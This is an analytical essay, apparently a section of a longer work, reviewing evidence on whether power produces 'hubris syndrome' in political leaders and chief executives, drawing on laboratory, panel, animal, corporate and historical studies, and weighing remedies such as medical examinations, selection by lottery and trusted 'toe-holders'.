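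The money result also depends on leaving out 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. When Giurge and colleagues included these leaders, the effect of the extra option was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that leaders may behave better when they can work out who their followers are.

### People who take up real positions

A laboratory experiment that lasts an afternoon is very different from nine years in Downing Street. Panel studies, which survey the same people every few years, cover a more realistic period, but the people in them usually have only modest power.

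Li, Li, Feng and four colleagues (2020), in *Can becoming a leader change your personality?*, used American and Australian panel data to compare employees who moved into leadership with employees who did not. The new leaders became slightly more conscientious, meaning more organised, careful and dependable. This runs against hubris syndrome, since recklessness and neglect of detail are close to the opposite of conscientiousness. Human Resources Online reports that the study found no significant link with emotional stability. Leeds University Business School's *Can becoming a leader change your personality?* suggests giving promising employees informal leadership roles to help them develop.

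The lead researcher, Wen-Dong Li, attributes the change to habit, saying that people repeat the behaviour their role requires until it becomes part of their personality. That seems plausible, and it would apply to bad habits too. A new supervisor who is careless will soon hear about it from her manager, but a prime minister with a large majority can ignore a warning without consequences for years. If Li is right about the mechanism, ignoring warnings could become a habit.

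In *Longitudinal bidirectional associations between personality and becoming a leader*, Asselmann, Holst and Specht (2022) used a large German household panel to test whether personality influences who becomes a leader, and whether becoming one changes personality. They found clear signs of selection. Years before promotion, future leaders were already more extraverted, more emotionally stable and more willing to take risks than people who never led. Future leaders also became more extraverted and more willing to take risks as promotion approached. A researcher who measured them only once before promotion, several years earlier, might have attributed these increases to leadership.

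After promotion, the German leaders became less extraverted, less conscientious and less willing to take risks, while their self-esteem rose. Higher self-esteem and lower conscientiousness fit the idea that power encourages hubris, but greater caution does not. The fall in conscientiousness also contradicts the American and Australian result. Together, the panels give little support to the idea that becoming a leader generally makes people reckless.

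Household panel studies are still a weak test of the syndrome. Hardly any participants run a country or a large company, and most of the leaders had bosses of their own. Participants in such surveys also rate themselves. Someone who has grown contemptuous of criticism is unlikely to admit it, and may well report being more careful and dependable than ever. Ratings by subordinates would be much more informative.

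Only one well-known study of politicians comes close to random assignment. In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (2016), Daniel Enemark and colleagues recruited Zambian politicians who had narrowly won or lost an election. Narrow winners and losers should be similar on average, so later differences between them are probably due to holding office. The politicians played games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour. Those who had held office reciprocated more.

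Holding office changed how these people behaved, which is evidence against the view that selection explains everything. But it did not make them contemptuous of others. If anything, it made them more attentive to what they owed, perhaps because politicians who never return favours get little done. This reciprocity isn't hubris, though it has its own dangers, since corrupt deals also depend on it.

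The method also works only where the result was close, a limit that a larger sample would not remove. Owen and Davidson think the danger is greatest after overwhelming success, whereas a politician who won by thirty votes has good reason to stay humble. Landslide winners would be better to study, but they differ from the losers in too many ways for luck to explain the result.

### Mice, monkeys and brain chemistry

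Researchers can arrange victories for animals and observe the effects, which they may not do with politicians. *Scientists Have Measured How Power Changes the Brains of Mice* (Armitage, 2026) describes an experiment that Tingting Zhou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2017. Two mice enter a narrow tube from opposite ends, and the dominant one pushes the other out backwards. Zhou and colleagues found cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, that were active when a mouse made an effort to push or to stand its ground. When they used light to switch on neurons in that area, a mouse beat a previously dominant opponent 90% of the time.

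Repeated winning strengthened the connection to these cells from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. All the mice that won more than six times with the help of the light kept their new rank without it. Most of those that won fewer than five times lost theirs. The advantage also carried over to a different contest. Winning can therefore physically change the brain in a way that makes further winning more likely. Selection cannot explain this effect, because the researchers chose which mice would win.

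The mice changed mostly by becoming more persistent. Pushing harder in a tube is not evidence of the refusal to take advice seen in hubris syndrome, and it isn't clearly overconfidence either, because these mice do win. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the syndrome fades once a leader loses power, since the mice that had changed permanently also kept their rank.

In 1984 Michael Raleigh, Michael McGuire and colleagues reported that dominant male vervet monkeys had about twice as much serotonin in their blood as subordinate males. Serotonin carries signals between nerve cells and affects mood and impulse control, among other things. Its level changed with rank, rising in males that became dominant and falling in those that lost their position. Owen and Davidson propose the same pattern for hubris, a change that comes with power and goes when power is lost. However,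 blood serotonin is a poor guide to serotonin in the brain.

In 1991 Raleigh and McGuire's team tested the reverse. They removed the top-ranking male from each of 12 groups, leaving two males, and gave one of them a drug or supplement that raises serotonin activity. The treated male became dominant in all 12 groups, which would happen by chance only once in 4,096 times. When the same males received drugs that lower serotonin activity, the untreated males became dominant instead.

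So in vervets, rank and serotonin affect each other. Selection and change both operate in the same animals, and an observer who arrived after the group had settled could not tell how much each had contributed to the link. The treated males spent more time in friendly contact with the females, whose support helped them reach the top without fighting their way up. If high serotonin does anything similar in people, it may help explain how leaders win support, but it seems an unlikely source of contempt.

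The neuroscientist Trevor Robbins proposes a mechanism for human leaders in *Neurobiological and Neuropsychological Perspectives on the Hubris Syndrome* (2025), a chapter of the Cambridge volume on hubris. He suggests that the chronic stress of leadership depletes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, and that this shortage interacts with the leader's existing temperament and disturbs the decision-making circuits that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex controls. People with damage to this region, which lies low in the middle of the front of the brain, often make disastrous choices even though their intelligence is intact.

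Robbins calls this a novel hypothesis, and nobody has tested it in leaders. Stress builds up over years, which would fit a late onset, and it should ease after the leader leaves office, which would fit remission. The hypothesis also allows for leaders who never change, since they may have begun with a different temperament.

There are several reasons to doubt this. The vervet results suggest the opposite, at least for blood serotonin, which was highest in the top-ranking males. Tobore cites experiments in which people with high social power had a healthier cardiovascular response than people with low power, while those who stood to lose a privileged position reacted physically as if under threat. Leaders should therefore suffer most when their position is insecure, but Owen and Davidson expect hubris in those who feel secure and face little constraint.

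The hypothesis also has to explain why stress should produce grandiosity in particular. Many people without power live under chronic stress, and exhausted nurses, for example, do not usually become grandiose. Psychiatrists have more often linked a shortage of these brain chemicals to depression than to elation. Robbins could answer that temperament determines how stress affects a person, or that stress only weakens judgement while success makes leaders sure of themselves. But then temperament and success would explain most of the change, and depletion would explain the bad decisions better than the hubris.

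### Power acting on existing dispositions

Several of the experiments found that power affected some people much more than others. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a brain-imaging study in which Pauwels and colleagues asked people in a leader's role to rate unequal divisions of money. Leaders who tended to put themselves first showed less activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps with planning and self-restraint, when the division favoured them but not when it disadvantaged them. This may reflect weaker control over self-interest, as the researchers conclude, but the region is also involved in working memory and other functions, so the lower activity could also mean that these leaders found the divisions easy to rate.

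Bendahan and colleagues measured the leaders' personalities and hormones before the second experiment. Leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but as their power grew, their selfish choices increased about as much as anyone else's. Power increased selfishness more than twice as steeply in leaders whose testosterone was one standard deviation above the mean as in those one standard deviation below it.

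The honesty result is a problem for selection panels, which would naturally look for honest candidates. In this game, honesty predicted how leaders behaved at first but not how they responded to more power. However, one experiment with 168 students is too little evidence to base a recruitment policy on. The testosterone result has some support from a study by Nicole Mead and colleagues, whose title PsyPost gives as "Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism Among Individuals With High Baseline Testosterone". The toxic component is a sense of entitlement and a readiness to exploit people. If a brief experience of power can increase it, then narcissism, the usual rival explanation for hubris, may itself be partly a response to power.

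The most sensible account of how these results fit together is Guinote and Kim's view that disposition helps people gain power, and power then inflates their sense of superiority. According to *Hubris, ancient and modern*, they also argue that powerful positions give people the means to carry out their goals. That could happen without any change of personality, because someone who always wanted to override his colleagues may only have gained the authority to do it. The inflated sense of superiority is a real change, and on this view it should be greatest in people who were already inclined to feel superior.

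If Guinote and Kim are right, average results will make power look safer than it is. Suppose promotion makes one leader in ten more arrogant by one standard deviation and doesn't change the other nine. The average change would be a tenth of a standard deviation, which most panel studies would report as negligible. Researchers could check for this by measuring the spread of scores as well as the average. If a minority change a great deal, leaders' scores should spread out more in the years after promotion than the scores of similar people who were never promoted.

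## Estimating how risk grows with time, success and weak constraint

If power changes a few people a great deal and most people hardly at all, anyone assessing a leader needs to know how large the minority is and what makes someone likely to join it. In the best available count, published in 2009, Owen and Davidson judged that four of 26 British prime ministers and one of 18 American presidents definitely had hubris syndrome, a total of 5 of 44, or 11%.

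Five cases are very few. Wilson's method, a standard calculation for small samples, gives the range of true rates that the count does not rule out:

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (5/44), n is the number of leaders (44), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 5% to 24%. Owen and Davidson were uncertain about two more presidents, and counting both as cases raises the observed share to 16%.

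The figure of 26 prime ministers probably counts some people more than once, since only 19 people led Britain between January 1908 and the paper's publication. Stanley Baldwin, for example, took office three times. Counting each person once would make the rate 5 of 37, or about 14%, which is still well inside the interval.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in a small sample, and there are bigger reasons to treat 11% as a rough guide. Two men made all the judgements based on biographies, and they knew how each career had ended. If stricter raters had rejected two of the five cases, the rate would be 7%.

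The exclusions also lower the rate. Owen ruled out leaders with an existing psychiatric disorder, so they could not become cases, but they stayed in the total. By his count, seven presidents had a mental illness in office. Without them, the American rate would be 1 of 11, or 9%, instead of 6%.

Finally, all 44 led democracies, where opponents and colleagues could remove them. Members of Parliament forced out all four British cases between elections, and George W. Bush had to leave after two terms. The count therefore can't show how many leaders would change if they had another ten years and nobody could stop them.

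It is also a rate per leader, even though some leaders served much longer than others. Andrew Bonar Law was prime minister for seven months, while Franklin Roosevelt was president for twelve years. A yearly rate is more useful for forecasting. The two countries had about 200 years of leadership between them in this period, so five onsets is roughly 2.5% a year. At that rate, a leader who stayed for ten years would have a 22% chance of developing the syndrome (1 − 0.975¹⁰), assuming the risk is the same every year.

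### When the five leaders changed

Owen and Davidson estimated when hubris syndrome began in each of the five leaders, and Owen has elsewhere linked the change in three of them to different events.

| Leader | Took office | Time in office at onset | What was happening | Other events Owen has linked to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neville Chamberlain | May 1937 | 1 year | Crisis over Czechoslovakia | |
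| Tony Blair | May 1997 | About 2 years | War in Kosovo | |
| David Lloyd George | December 1916 | About 2 years | Victory in the First World War | Loss of a restraining colleague in March 1921, after more than 4 years |
| George W. Bush | January 2001 | Just over 2 years | Invasion of Iraq | Attacks of September 2001, after 8 months |
| Margaret Thatcher | May 1979 | 9 years | The year after her third election victory | Falklands War and miners' strike, after 3 to 6 years |

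Lloyd George became prime minister midway through the First World War, leading a coalition of Liberals and Conservatives. He depended on persuasion and took trouble to conciliate people. After the armistice in November 1918, the public acclaimed him as the man who had won the war, and his coalition won the next month's election by a landslide. He then began to govern more like a president, travelling from one international conference to another and interfering in his ministers' work. In September 1922 he came close to war with Turkey, and in October Conservative MPs voted to leave the coalition, which ended his premiership. The armistice fits Owen and Davidson's date, but much of the conduct people hold against him comes from 1921 and 1922. Owen says that Lloyd George's hubris owed a good deal to the departure of Bonar Law, the Conservative leader, who left the Cabinet in March 1921 because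 of poor health.

Chamberlain took over from Baldwin without fighting an election as party leader. In February 1938 his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, resigned after Chamberlain overrode him about talks with Italy. That September Chamberlain flew to Germany three times to see Hitler, and at Munich he agreed that Germany could take the mainly German-speaking borderlands of Czechoslovakia. Huge crowds cheered him on his return. Owen includes him among the politicians in whom war, or the threat of it, seems to bring on hubris. But Chamberlain is an awkward case, because his military chiefs had advised him that Britain could not save Czechoslovakia, so he was hardly ignoring advice. He also changed course within weeks of Hitler's occupation of Prague in March 1939 and guaranteed Poland's independence, which would probably have been harder for a man who had lost contact with reality.

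Blair had never held a government post when he became prime minister, with a majority of 179. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks to force its troops out of Kosovo, and Blair pressed his allies to prepare a ground invasion. Owen thinks the war left the American president, Bill Clinton, cautious and willing to give Russian diplomacy some of the credit for the Serbian withdrawal, while Blair began to develop the syndrome that he showed in full after September 2001. One of Clinton's staff said Blair had "sprinkled too much adrenaline on his cornflakes". The comparison is useful because the two leaders shared a war and a victory, but Clinton had more reason to be careful because he would have had to supply many of the troops for an invasion.

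Skidelsky thinks the most telling part of Owen's 2007 book is its account of how Blair gradually undermined Cabinet government to get his way on Iraq. If that account is right, a forecaster can't treat weak constraint as a separate cause that was there from the start, because Blair helped create it.

Bush became president after a disputed election in which he lost the popular vote, so he had no overwhelming success behind him. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, his approval rating rose to about 90%. Owen thinks the attacks stimulated a growing hubris over Iraq, and that Bush had nobody to restrain him because his vice president, Dick Cheney, made it worse. The onset date in the 2009 paper is much later, around the invasion in March 2003. Six weeks after the invasion began, Bush landed on an aircraft carrier and gave a speech in front of a banner reading "Mission Accomplished".

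Four of the five leaders therefore changed within about two years, in a crisis or just after a victory. On its face, this supports success and crisis as causes much better than long service. Thatcher is the only late case, and even the date of her change is doubtful, because Skidelsky's review of Owen's 2007 book traces her overconfidence to the Falklands victory of 1982 and the defeat of the miners in 1985.

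The support is weaker than it looks, because most leaders leave within a few years and so have no chance of a late onset. Only four leaders in the study served for more than eight years without a break: Herbert Asquith, Franklin Roosevelt, Thatcher and Blair. Excluding the years after a leader had already changed, the study covers about 170 years of leadership within the first eight years of a term in office, with four onsets, and only about six years beyond that point, with one onset. The yearly risk is therefore roughly 2% in the first eight years and 17% afterward. But the second figure is based on a single case, Thatcher, and if the yearly risk never rose, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing at least one late onset.

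It is also unclear when to start counting a leader's time in power. Lloyd George had spent eleven years in the Cabinet before he became prime minister, and Chamberlain had been Chancellor of the Exchequer for more than five, whereas Blair had never held government office.

Many leaders also went through a victory or a crisis without developing hubris syndrome. Ronald Reagan carried 49 states in 1984, George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in 1991 and had an approval rating close to 90%, and Churchill led Britain through most of a world war. To estimate how much success or crisis adds to the risk, a researcher would have to list every such episode, count how many leaders changed afterwards, and adjust for wars producing more memoirs and more conspicuous mistakes than quiet years do.

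Selten is much more worried about time. He writes that a growing body of evidence puts heads of government who have served for more than eight or ten years at "ultra-high risk", but he gives no figures and cites no study for this. His historical examples fit the claim. Napoleon had ruled France for more than twelve years when he invaded Russia in 1812, a campaign in which 400,000 to 500,000 soldiers died. Mao Zedong had ruled China for more than eight years when he began the Great Leap Forward in 1958, which caused a famine that killed between 15 and 55 million people. But both men had also had enormous success and faced almost no constraint, so their cases can't separate the effect of time from the effects of the other two. Any list of prime ministers and presidents is also too short to separate them. There are far more chief executives, and their companies publish a great deal about them.

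### Success, praise and weak boards

When one company buys another, it usually pays more than the market price, and the excess is called the premium. If a company's shares are worth $1 billion and the buyer pays $1.4 billion, the premium is 40%, and the buyer's chief executive presumably believes he can add at least $400 million of value. The investor Warren Buffett wrote in 1981 that many such buyers think of themselves as princesses whose kisses will turn toads into princes.

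In a 1997 study, Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick examined the premiums paid in 106 large acquisitions. Chief executives paid more when their own company had recently done well, when the press had recently praised them, and when they scored high on a measure of self-importance. These links were stronger when the board was less vigilant, meaning that many directors worked for the company or the chief executive also chaired the board. The buyers' shareholders lost money on average, and lost more when the signs of hubris were stronger and the premium higher.

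This is good evidence that success and weak constraint are dangerous together, although 106 deals is a small sample for testing a combination of factors. It does not show that anyone's personality changed, because Hayward and Hambrick compared executives with one another, and the self-important ones may have been just as self-important at twenty-five. A successful company may also pay more simply because it has more cash and more valuable shares to pay with.

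Later evidence complicates the finding on press praise. *Performance deviations and acquisition premiums* (2016) reports that celebrity chief executives tended to pay smaller premiums than others, but paid higher ones when their company's earlier performance had departed from the industry average. Praise alone, then, does not seem to make people reckless. Perhaps celebrated executives normally protect their reputations and gamble only when something unusual has happened.

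The evidence on boards has had more support. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate suggested in 2008 that independent directors might prevent acquisitions by overconfident executives. Later researchers confirmed this for fairly small boards with a majority of outsiders. Under such boards, overconfidence led to a smaller increase in the number of companies an executive bought, especially companies in unrelated businesses. The executives were presumably no less confident, but their directors were better at stopping them, so this is evidence about decisions and not about character.

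### Executives who keep buying companies

To find out whether success changes people, researchers need to follow the same executive across deals. In *Are Overconfident CEOs Born or Made?*, Billett and Qian (2008) did this using the acquisition histories of individual chief executives. They judged each deal by its announcement effect, which is the change in the buyer's share price when investors hear the news, adjusted for movements in the wider market.

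First deals had no effect on average, but later ones had a negative effect. According to Newswise's *Researchers Link Questionable Mergers to CEO Arrogance*, which describes the same research, the deals took place between 1980 and 2002 and the average loss on later ones was 1.5%. For a company worth $10 billion, that would be $150 million.

Executives whose earlier deals had turned out well were more likely to buy another company, but their earlier success did not make the later deals any better. They also bought more of their own company's shares before later deals than before first ones. Someone knowingly wasting shareholders' money would be unlikely to do that, so they probably believed the deals were good.

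Billett and Qian explain the pattern by self-attribution bias, the habit of crediting good results to one's own ability. They think luck largely decides how an acquisition turns out. If each deal has an even chance of success and 64 executives make three deals each, about eight will succeed every time, and those eight will look brilliant to others and to themselves. Aristotle described roughly the same sequence, at least up to the point where lucky people credit their own talents.

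Luck could also produce some of the decline without any change in the executives, but it would not produce the 1.5% loss on later deals. If executives who do well on their first deal are more likely to make a second, those who make later deals include many who were lucky the first time, and their results should fall back towards the average. The average first deal had no effect on share prices, so this would bring later deals down only to about zero.

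Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2009) raise a more serious objection in *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions*. They show mathematically that returns should also decline from deal to deal when chief executives are rational and learn from experience. For example, a cautious beginner might bid only for obvious bargains. After a few deals she can judge a target's value more accurately, so she is willing to bid closer to it. Her profit on each deal shrinks, although her judgement has improved. Declining returns alone are therefore not enough to show hubris.

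Their own data make the usual story even harder to believe. In an earlier working paper, *Corporate serial acquisitions* (2007), Aktas and his colleagues split chief executives into those likely to be hubristic and those more likely to be rational. Returns fell from deal to deal among the rational ones, as the theory predicts, and rose among the hubristic ones. In a further test on large American takeovers, the researchers found that both kinds of executive adjusted their bids in response to how investors had reacted to their previous deals.

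If that is right, these hubristic executives still responded to some criticism. They may have overpaid at first and then learned from the fall in their share price, which nobody can hide from a boss. This doesn't show that they listened to their colleagues, since someone can follow the stock market closely and still treat colleagues with contempt.

Petmezas and Doukas, in *Acquisitions, Overconfident Managers and Self-attribution Bias*, find that overconfident buyers earn lower returns, which agrees with Billett and Qian's results. However, one of their two measures of overconfidence was whether the deal came late in a series, so the result on that measure partly repeats the familiar finding that later deals do worse. Their other measure, managers' dealings in their own company's shares, avoids this problem.

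*When Overconfident CEOs Deliver Higher Returns* (2026) argues that overconfident executives can do better than others in acquisition waves, when many companies in an industry are buying at once. If so, boldness can be an advantage in the right circumstances, as it was in Thatcher's gamble on the Falklands.

Research on repeat buyers follows individuals over time, so it comes closer than the premium study to showing a change in the person. But at most it shows a change in how highly executives rate their own skill at one kind of transaction. That would cover two of Owen and Davidson's fourteen symptoms, excessive confidence and exaggerated self-belief. Nobody checked whether the same executives had become isolated or messianic, or had begun to despise advice.

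### Years at the head of a company

Acquisitions are good evidence of how risk grows with success but weak evidence of how it grows with time, since an executive can make five in two years. Other researchers have compared executives' performance early and late in their tenure.

The largest study, *CEO Tenure and Firm Value* by Limbach and three colleagues, covers the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, from 1992 to 2017. It measures each company's market value relative to the cost of its assets, including intangible ones such as research. On average, this ratio rose for about 14 years after a chief executive took charge and then fell.

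Boards tend to dismiss bad executives early, so those who last 14 years are an unusually good group, which could explain some of the rise. Limbach and his colleagues therefore also studied chief executives who died suddenly between 1950 and 2017, since an unexpected death is unrelated to the company's performance. Share prices fell when executives died early in their tenure and rose when long-serving ones died. Investors evidently thought some companies would be better off without their long-serving chief executives.

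Limbach and his colleagues found more support for attributing this to changes in the business than to hubris in the executive, who on their account stays much the same. Value peaked earlier in fast-changing industries, for older executives and for specialists. More adaptable executives were associated with rising value for 25% to 30% longer than less adaptable ones. An engineer who was the perfect choice for a company in 1995 could be the wrong one in 2010 with exactly the same personality. Hubris syndrome, by contrast, is a change in the executive's personality that can happen even if the job stays the same.

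Danny Miller made a similar argument in *Stale in the Saddle* (1991). He found that long-serving chief executives were less likely to have a strategy and organisation that suited their company's circumstances, and that this mismatch seemed to hurt financial performance. The problem was worse in uncertain markets and where a few people owned much of the company. Concentrated ownership may matter because it can protect a chief executive from dismissal, particularly if he is one of the owners. If so, this is slight evidence that time in power does more harm where constraint is weak.

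Researchers disagree widely about when a chief executive has stayed too long. ScienceBlog reports a study of 365 American companies by Xueming Luo and colleagues, who put the best length of tenure at 4.8 years, about nine years less than Limbach's estimate. The average chief executive in their sample served for 7.6 years. Luo's team measured companies' relationships with employees and customers instead of market value. The longer an executive stayed, the stronger the relationship with employees became, while the relationship with customers eventually weakened. That pattern fits badly with the idea that executives grow more contemptuous of others, because employees should be the first to notice.

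The review article *CEO tenure* describes the evidence in this field as inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. It notes that researchers have used years in office as a proxy for many different things, including an executive's power. Tenure can bring both expertise and power, and a study that measures only the company's results can't separate their effects.

Two studies measured the executives themselves. *Effects of an advancing tenure on CEO cognitive complexity* (2020) analysed how 684 chief executives answered questions in quarterly conference calls, and found that their thinking became substantially more complex over the years. The amount of power an executive held made only a modest difference, and there was no sign of a reversal after many years. This change does not look like hubris, because a leader so certain of being right that cost and practicality no longer matter ought to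 give simpler answers over time. But these are averages, which would hide any minority whose thinking became simpler, and a person can give a sophisticated answer and still ignore everybody's advice.

The other study, *Situational Antecedents of CEO Regulatory Focus* (Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024), distinguished two ways of pursuing goals. People with a promotion focus think mainly about growth and achievement, while people with a prevention focus think mainly about safety and what to avoid. The sample came from large American companies between 2004 and 2014. According to the journal's summary, *How CEOs' job demands influence how they pursue goals*, a company's performance relative to its competitors affected how promotion-focused its chief executive was, and the strength of the effect depended on tenure and pressure from activists.

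Jenkins-Smalley's *Study of Business Leaders reveals How Performance & Tenure Reshape the CEO Mindset* reports that success made executives more promotion-focused, in a sample of 594 executives at 377 companies. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy's explanation is that executives worry less about losing their jobs when their companies are beating their rivals. If he is right, success changes how people think partly by making constraint feel weaker, even when the board's powers haven't changed. Success and weak constraint would then overlap as risks, and a forecaster who adds something for each would count the overlap twice.

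Tenure had a different effect. The longer executives had been in office, the less the company's performance affected their mindset. Graf-Vlachy and colleagues had predicted this, partly because people get used to bad news and partly because boards become less inclined to dismiss a long-serving executive over poor results. They describe such executives as complacent, less ambitious and inclined to leave things as they are. A complacent leader is unlikely to be restless and reckless but, like a hubristic leader, he no longer responds much to evidence of failure.

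The business research gives some support to Selten's point about time, but mostly for a different problem from the one he describes. Long service seems to make executives less responsive and, eventually, less suited to their companies. None of these studies shows that it makes them grandiose.

### Rulers with little to restrain them

Chief executives still answer to boards and shareholders. Autocrats should be the clearest test of long tenure combined with weak constraint, because many rule for decades and few people can safely contradict them.

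Freedman argues that the danger is much greater in repressive autocracies than in democracies. A supreme leader is isolated from the effects of his decisions and surrounded by advisers with every reason to flatter him, which Freedman expects to encourage any hubristic tendencies. He supports the argument by contrasting Churchill's depression with what he calls the psychoses of Hitler and Stalin, but these three leaders are hardly a fair sample.

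Economists have studied larger samples, though they measure a country's growth rather than its leader's personality. *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, examined what happened to economic growth after national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. As with the chief executives, the timing of these deaths was more or less random. Growth often changed after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but there was little sign of this in democracies. Individual leaders therefore seem to matter most where they are least constrained, which would make any change in their personality more dangerous. The study does not provide evidence that such changes occur.

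In *The dictator effect* (2015), Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden studied years in office directly and found that long rule by dictators was associated with slower economic growth and weaker institutions. Their finding agrees with Selten's warning about time, and unlike the business studies, it concerns people with very great power.

Still, worse results don't show that a ruler's personality has changed. A ruler who gives contracts and offices to his supporters every year will gradually damage the economy even if he is no greedier in his twentieth year than in his first. Bad information can do the same. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported grain harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state took grain from starving villages partly because of those reports. Mao had helped to create a system in which officials were afraid to tell the truth, but even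 a ruler with no hubris would have made terrible decisions with such figures.

The length of a ruler's tenure also depends partly on the economy. A dictator whose country prospers may find it easier to stay in power, which would make long rule look better than it is. But poor countries with weak institutions may find it harder to remove a bad ruler, which would make long rule look worse. Researchers could reduce this problem by using Limbach and his colleagues' method to compare growth after the sudden deaths of rulers who had served for three years and for twenty. If long rule itself harms growth, growth should improve more after the long-serving rulers die, though this would not show whether they had become hubristic.

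Freedman's example of a supreme leader is Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the last Shah of Iran, who had been on the throne for 37 years when mass protests broke out in 1978. He was secretly dying of cancer. He could not decide whether to share power with the opposition or crush it, so he did neither, and he lost his throne the next year. Freedman attributes the crisis to years of poor decisions, many of which the Shah made while he was healthy. He may have been hubristic in those years, but at the end he was indecisive and anxious about his legacy.

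## Limiting or reversing the change

### Before a leader takes office

Like the Shah, François Mitterrand hid a cancer while in power. He became president of France in 1981 and kept the secret for 11 years, while his personal doctor issued regular public statements about his health. According to Medical Xpress' *World leaders must be more open about their health* (2008), Owen cited this case when he proposed that everyone who runs for president or prime minister should have an independent medical examination, and that leaders should have another every year in office. He wanted party rules to require the first examination and exclude candidates' own doctors from it. A candidate with something to hide would then either not stand or disclose it voluntarily.

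McCartney (2008), in *The President's records*, objects that the public may imagine a disability where there is none. Norwegian voters did not react that way when their prime minister, Kjell Magne Bondevik, announced in 1998 that he was suffering from depression. He returned to work after four weeks of treatment, more respected than before.

An examination might reveal a cancer or a history of mania, but it cannot detect a change that has not yet begun. Leaders can also refuse to be examined. In November 2016 three American psychiatrists wrote to Barack Obama recommending that Donald Trump have an impartial medical evaluation before taking office, but an outgoing president cannot order one. David Nicholl and Trisha Greenhalgh, whose article BMJ Group (2026) summarises, still think such an assessment would be appropriate. For hubris, yearly checks would be useful mainly because they leave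 a record. If the same examiner interviewed a leader and a few of the leader's staff every year from the start, a later assessor would have the baseline that is now missing.

Parties and boards could also change how they choose leaders. *Human Me Sources or Human We Sources* (2024), an appeal to organisational psychologists, points out that winning a leadership role may itself make people feel special and superior, and that researchers have hardly studied how hiring and promotion affect narcissistic leaders. Berger, Osterloh and colleagues (2020), in *How to prevent leadership hubris?*, tested an old remedy, letting luck play an obvious part in selection. In 1718 the University of Basel began choosing professors by lot from a shortlist of up to three, to stop powerful families from fixing appointments.

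The researchers put 864 students into groups of six and gave them a general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups the top scorer became leader, in another third a lottery picked one of the top three, and in the rest a lottery picked from all six members. Each leader then divided money between themselves and their five followers. Among leaders who had overestimated their scores, 11 of the 28 top scorers took a selfish share, compared with 3 of the 25 whom the lottery had picked from the top three.

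This apparently large benefit almost disappears when all the leaders are counted. Among those who had not overestimated themselves, the published results imply that 4 of 20 top scorers and 10 of 23 lottery winners were selfish. Altogether, 15 of 48 leaders were selfish after open competition and 13 of 48 after the mixed method. The lottery also produced less able leaders, reducing their average advantage over their followers from about seven correct answers to three and a half. IZA, a labour economics institute, describes another comparison, in which choosing managers for their skills worked considerably better than a lottery or letting people put themselves forward. Even if a lottery did make new leaders humbler, nobody knows whether they would still be humble nine years later.

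### Toe-holders

Once a leader is in office, Owen puts a lot of faith in toe-holders, trusted people close to the leader who can tell them unwelcome truths and hold them back. Owen told The Conversation that his own toe-holders are his wife and an assistant who has worked for him for 30 years, and that Louis Howe, Franklin Roosevelt's adviser, coined the term. A toe-holder can object early and in private, while the leader can still back down without embarrassment.

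Howe ran Roosevelt's 1912 campaign for the New York state senate when typhoid kept Roosevelt in bed, then went with him to Washington as his chief of staff at the Navy Department. Howe died in April 1936, and within ten months Roosevelt had won a landslide and announced his Supreme Court plan. The landslide explains Roosevelt's overconfidence as well as Howe's absence does, so the timing doesn't show that Howe would have stopped him. Roosevelt also governed for nine years without Howe, and Owen and Davidson did not judge that he had the syndrome.

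Andrew Bonar Law is a worse fit. Owen blames Bonar Law's departure for much of Lloyd George's hubris, but the proposed onset of that hubris came more than two years earlier, when the two men still talked almost every day. At best, Bonar Law limited the change without preventing it.

That leaves William Whitelaw as the best test. He had lost the Conservative leadership to Thatcher in 1975 and then served her loyally, so she could listen to him without fearing a rival. He had a stroke in December 1987 and resigned the next month. Owen and Davidson date her change to 1988, as one would expect if Whitelaw had been restraining her. But she had also won her third general election in June 1987, and if success caused the change, it would have appeared at about the same time. The two events were only seven months apart and the onset is known only to the year, so we can't tell the two explanations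 apart from this one case.

Thatcher's conduct while Whitelaw was still in government is more informative, and it gives little support to the idea that he restrained her. He was her deputy when she dismissed ministers who disagreed with her in 1981, and when Heseltine walked out in 1986. In 1985 he returned from Scotland alarmed by public anger over the existing property tax, and his push for reform helped start the process that led to the poll tax. The suggestion that he calmed her after the Falklands is also weak, because he had been beside her since 1975 and his constant presence can't easily explain why her behaviour changed and then changed back.

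Whitelaw also settled quarrels between ministers. Nobody replaced him in that role, and Thatcher's disputes with Howe and Lawson ended in their resignations. His departure may therefore have damaged the government without changing Thatcher. Researchers could get better evidence from leaders whose closest advisers died or fell ill suddenly, because the timing would have little to do with the leader's success. Nobody appears to have collected such cases.

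A leader can also dismiss toe-holders or stop inviting them to meetings. People who see a leader every day often miss a slow change, and some grow too attached to the leader to object. Howe "adopted FDR's ambitions as his own", according to the Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project's *Louis McHenry Howe (1871-1936)*. An adviser who shares the leader's goals will probably object to the methods more often than to the goals.

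Owen hasn't settled whether a toe-holder should work inside or outside the leader's organization. In the interview he said that toe-holders are not mentors and work with the leader. But in *Hubris syndrome*, an article for risk managers, he recommends a "mentor, trusted advisor or 'toe-holder'" from outside the company. An outsider has less to lose by being blunt, but mostly hears the leader's own version of events.

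### Humour, mentors and boards

Owen and Davidson think that humour and cynicism help protect a leader. This is reasonable, because it is hard to joke about oneself and feel chosen by history at the same time. However, the evidence comes from impressions of individual leaders, and humour may only be a sign that a leader was never at much risk.

A habit of taking criticism is easier to build deliberately. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings so that they would argue more freely. But the habit lasts only as long as the leader wants it to, and a leader who is developing hubris syndrome may abandon it, because contempt for advice is one of the symptoms.

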